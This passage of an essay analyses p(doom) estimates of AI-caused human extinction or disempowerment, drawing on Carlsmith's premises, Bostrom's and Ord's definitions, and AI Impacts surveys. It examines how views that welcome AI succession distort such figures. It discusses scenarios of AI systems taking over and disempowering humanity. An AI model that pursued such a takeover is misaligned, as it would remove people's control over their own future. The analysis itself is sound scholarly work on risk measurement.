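Because each figure assumes the ones before it, Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is his estimate of about 5 percent. The first five premises say what will happen, and by themselves they give 5.4 percent. The sixth is largely a verdict. A reader who accepts the first five figures but sees only a 10 percent chance that the result would be catastrophic gets

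0.054 × 0.10 = 0.0054

or about 0.5 percent. The estimate has fallen almost tenfold, and humans are exactly as likely as before to lose power.

The sixth premise involves some prediction, because how bad disempowerment would be depends partly on what the AIs would do afterwards. Carlsmith mentions several reasons for optimism. The AIs might be conscious and happy, or get what they want, or partly share our goals. All very intelligent minds might come to want the same things, perhaps because those things are right. He doubts this last idea, pointing out that a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win or to reduce poverty as it grows more intelligent, even if it learns what people mean by "good". But he admits that he had not thought much about this premise.

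Only some people who welcome succession can justify replacing the 95 percent with 10. Carlsmith's premise is about unintended disempowerment by systems that people no longer control. He allows that sharing power with AIs may ultimately be right, provided that people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, so he should object to Carlsmith's scenario and keep the figure high. The lower figure suits someone who judges only the result and thinks it would probably be good.

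For the same reason, the estimate leaves out any handover that humanity freely chose. Someone who considers even a chosen handover a catastrophe would have to add its probability separately.

Carlsmith published his estimate before ChatGPT existed. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent, but his note didn't say which premises he had revised. If he still put the sixth premise at 95 percent, someone who put it at 10 percent but otherwise agreed with him would now get a little over 1 percent.

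He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and that optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises gave anything from about 1 to 40 percent. Changing the verdict therefore shifts the answer about as much as his changes of mood did. But more research might reduce his uncertainty about the first five premises, whereas two people could study AI all their lives and still disagree about whether humans ought to be in charge.

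### What the standard definitions leave open

An agreed definition of existential catastrophe might seem to solve the problem. The two best-known definitions don't, because both leave room for succession.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the idea of existential risk into academic debate, defines it as a threat of the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential for desirable development. AIs that people built would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so every human could die without an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if the remaining AIs had a desirable future. Supporters and opponents of succession disagree about which futures count as desirable.

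The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith quotes Ord's explanation that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly, and a sufficiently advanced AI might be one, so the definition may protect humans less than it seems to.

Ord's definition is worded broadly for a good reason. If only *Homo sapiens* counted, our slow evolution into a wiser species over a million years would be a catastrophe. But the same wording allows someone who admires AI to accept the definition, expect every human to die, and report a p(doom) near zero. Many people instead count human extinction itself as an existential catastrophe, and they would give a much higher figure for the same forecast.

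Even people who share the same values may find "potential" hard to apply. Carlsmith asks whether a good future is still open when AIs could bring it about but almost certainly won't. In one sense it is, just as he could jump out of a window but won't. In that sense, a takeover by indifferent machines might destroy no potential. The alternative is to estimate how good the future will be and call any drastic fall in that estimate a catastrophe. But then astronomers could cause a catastrophe by discovering that the universe is much smaller than they had thought. Carlsmith leaves the problem unsolved, as Ord does.

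### What the pioneers have said

In the 2011 interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, the questioner asked Schmidhuber how likely badly made AI was to wipe us out. He answered, "Low for the next few months".

This was probably a joke. The question described a definite event, so he could answer it despite his relaxed attitude to succession, but he chose a period so short that hardly anyone would disagree. His other answers make the longer term look less safe. He thought the chance that an AI at or below the human level could make itself massively superhuman within hours or days was "high for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed almost there. He wrote that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", and guessed that the risks from AI were less predictable than those from threats such as advanced nanotechnology.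 These answers don't give a probability of extinction, because he also expects AIs to lose interest in humans, and they leave open whether he would have said 1 percent or 40 percent for the century.

People who share a forecast can give very different p(doom)s, depending on what they count as a catastrophe. Moravec expected machines to take over the Earth and doubted that humanity would last long afterward. Someone who made the same forecast and counted human extinction as a catastrophe would have to give a very high p(doom). Moravec thought humans should bow out gracefully, so his own p(doom) might have been close to zero.

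Sutton does give odds, but they are about timing. In March 2025 he told BetaKit there was a one in four chance that somebody would create human-like intelligence by 2030, and a one in two chance by 2040. His odds in July 2026, which Jin reports, were about humans understanding intelligence at a deep level, and he put those at one in ten by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Engineers might create human-like intelligence before anyone understands it, so the lower figure for 2030 need not mean that he had become less hopeful about the near future.

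Sutton also showed in his July remarks that he is willing to give odds on very uncertain questions. When someone asked him when learning from experience would have its "ChatGPT moment", the point at which the public suddenly notices it, he said that nobody could answer precisely and that he was only a modest scientist, but he then gave his odds. He does not seem to have given odds for a bad outcome.

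Sutton's remark to BetaKit that the worries about AI are "overblown" doesn't fill this gap, because it could mean either that extinction is unlikely or that it would matter less than people think. Most listeners would assume the first, but he has said things that support both.

### Wikipedia's zero

P(doom) began as an inside joke among AI researchers and became widely known in 2023. In August 2025, a table of well-known people's figures in Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* listed Sutton at 0 percent. According to a note, he rejects the possibility of an existential catastrophe caused by AI because he does not consider human extinction "necessarily bad". The article cited a recording of his talk in Singapore that June and Garrison Lovely's *Jacobin* article "Can Humanity Survive AI?" The note includes no quote from Sutton giving a figure, so an editor seems to have inferred the zero.

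If so, it was a poor inference. Saying that extinction is not necessarily bad means that some extinctions would be acceptable, but a p(doom) of zero requires that every extinction or permanent loss of power with any chance of happening would be acceptable. Sutton has not claimed that. His answer to Price about extinction was conditional, and he told Patel that succession could lead to "less good outcomes, bad outcomes".

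An outcome can be bad without being an existential catastrophe, so this admission does not quite refute the zero estimate. The best evidence for that estimate is probably Sutton's prediction in the Singapore talk that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". But the reason in the note was different, and three months later he was more cautious. By November 2026 Sutton was no longer in Wikipedia's table, which is reasonable if he never gave a number.

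While it stood, the entry placed Sutton beside people who mean something quite different by a low figure. The same table listed Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 percent, because he thinks such a catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. It listed the software engineer Grady Booch at roughly zero, and he compared the chance to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner. Both deny that the event will happen. If an AI seized a country's power grid tomorrow, they should raise their figures, but someone who answered zero because he approves of human extinction could keep his the same.

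The table also mixed different events and periods. The entry for Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is clearer than most because he specified both. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. A supporter of succession could accept or dispute this figure without deciding whether extinction would be bad.

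### Describing an outcome or judging it

The same difficulty arises in surveys that ask for probabilities. The largest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In its best-known question, researchers estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of an audience at Harvard, quotes this wording from the 2023 survey, in which the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

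The latest edition dates from December 2024 and was published by AI Impacts in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

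This question mostly describes an outcome, so two respondents with the same forecast should give the same answer, even if one would welcome extinction and the other dreads it. Only the word "severe" leaves some room for judgement, because someone who thinks humans would be better off without power might not call losing it severe.

AI Impacts also asks how good or bad it would be for humans to have machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can. Respondents divide 100 percent among five answers, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question asks for a value judgment, but only about the outcome "for humans". Someone who thinks happy machines would make up for our disappearance still has to consider how things turned out for us. The example in brackets also puts extinction under "extremely bad", so a person who imagines humanity dying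 out contentedly over many generations has to choose between following the example and giving her own view.

IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents to the 2023 edition of the survey saw a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the question's wording. In answer to another type of question, only 38 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 10 percent.

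The gap is weak evidence that any respondent favours succession or doesn't mind extinction or disempowerment, because the questions differ in other ways too. The outcome question names disempowerment, which a respondent might count as "on balance bad" in the other question. Dividing 100 percent among five answers may also lead people to choose different numbers than they would for a single event.

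Small changes of wording can have large effects in these surveys. In the latest edition, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large.

A clear description of the outcome doesn't make people agree on its probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used nearly the same question at the Harvard event, with a small addition about AI developing "unimpeded". The median answer before the discussion was between 40 and 60 percent, but the audience had chosen to attend a debate about AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames its question. These are reasons to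 doubt the figures' accuracy, but we know what they are supposed to measure.

The best way to compare forecasts from people with different values is to ask about events that anyone could recognise afterwards. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, said 70 percent. An event of that size would fall far short of succession, but the institute could ask just as neutrally about the death of half of humanity or the last election that affected who held power.

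### How many researchers accept succession

If very few researchers accept succession, their verdicts hardly affect the averages. Nobody seems to have measured how many do. Critch's guess of 1 to 10 percent of AI developers is the only widely quoted number, and it covers only those who would accept human extinction. He based it on private conversations. His reputation for worrying about extinction may have skewed it in either direction, by leading some people to hide their views from him and others to exaggerate them.

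Jaron Lanier's reports from researchers' dinners don't help much, because they don't show how many people hold the view, and people at dinner say provocative things to see how others react.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Most researchers are therefore probably not eager for machines to take over soon. But the others do not all support succession. Some may think that the danger is small, or that a slowdown would help a rival country. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor might even want to go slowly to build a better one.

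It is easy to calculate how much a small group could matter. Suppose that 5 percent of respondents expect humans to lose control with a probability of 80 percent, but answer 0 when a survey asks about "doom", because they don't regard this as doom. The mean is then too low by

0.05 × 80 = 4 percentage points

The error would be 0.8 points at the lower end of Critch's range and 8 points at the upper end. If the true mean were around 20 percent, an error of 4 points would be noticeable but would hardly change the overall picture.

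The median is less sensitive. In the latest AI Impacts results, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. If 5 percent of the sample had answered 0 percent for this reason and changed their answers to 80 percent, the share giving at least 10 percent would rise to 56 percent, and the share giving at least 25 percent would rise from 26 to 31 percent. The median would still be between 10 and 25 percent, probably at 10, since people like round numbers. In any case, AI Impacts asked about a described outcome, so respondents had little reason to answer 0 merely because they approved of it.

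Who takes part in the survey may matter more. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at any of six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. If supporters of succession are especially common there, the survey would miss many of them. It would also miss unusually worried colleagues like Hubinger.

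A survey could settle much of this by also asking for the probability that humans permanently lose control, and whether the respondent would find that acceptable if the AIs were conscious and flourishing. It could then ask whether the respondent's answer would change if most people objected.

### Undefined or unstated

P(doom) is usually well defined even for someone who accepts succession. Once a person has a forecast and has decided which outcomes count as a loss, the formula gives a probability. It may be low, as it was for the person who counted only the loss of value and got 15 percent.

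Sutton has not stated his probability of catastrophe, but his remarks allow a rough reconstruction of which outcomes he would count as catastrophes. If he requires change to be voluntary, he should count both kinds of killing in the invented forecast, which total 30 percent. He should also count the future in which humans live on without power, unless they gave it up willingly, and that could raise the total to 60 percent. If he cares only about whether the successors are valuable, his total is 15 percent.

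A person's probability of catastrophe is undefined if they have no settled view about which outcomes would be bad. It can also be undefined if "good" means whatever the survivors approve of, as one reading of Schmidhuber suggests. The probability of catastrophe would then be 0 for any future with approving survivors. But if AIs killed everyone and then broke down, there would be no survivors to approve or disapprove, so the definition could not classify the outcome most people would consider the worst.

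People have good reasons to refuse to give a single probability of doom. In the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant complains that the term could mean the probability of an AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, or the loss of all value. A supporter of succession has more reason than most to care about these differences, because people will think he expects humans to be safe if he says 0 percent and that he is horrified if he says 80 percent.

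It is also unclear how anyone could check such a number. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. But he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Humanity has no record of earlier superintelligences from which to work out a rate.

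A researcher who builds AI has a further reason for caution, because the outcome depends partly on what he and his colleagues decide. It would be strange for a driver to forecast a 10 percent chance of running the next red light, as if he had no control over it, and people might reasonably ask him to brake.

These objections apply to a single, unexplained number, not to probabilities in general. Carlsmith gave figures despite his doubts because vague phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder to see where people disagree. The participant who complained about p(doom) also thinks that people who work on preventing an AI takeover should have a rough idea of how likely one is. Almost everyone who decides whether to build a superintelligence has to guess what the result will be, and they act on that guess even if they never state it.

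A supporter of succession can avoid most of the confusion by giving separate probabilities that humans lose control, that they die out, and that AIs kill people who wanted to live. Sutton has already given odds on when researchers will understand intelligence, and he could give odds on these events too, whether or not he considers human DNA sacred.
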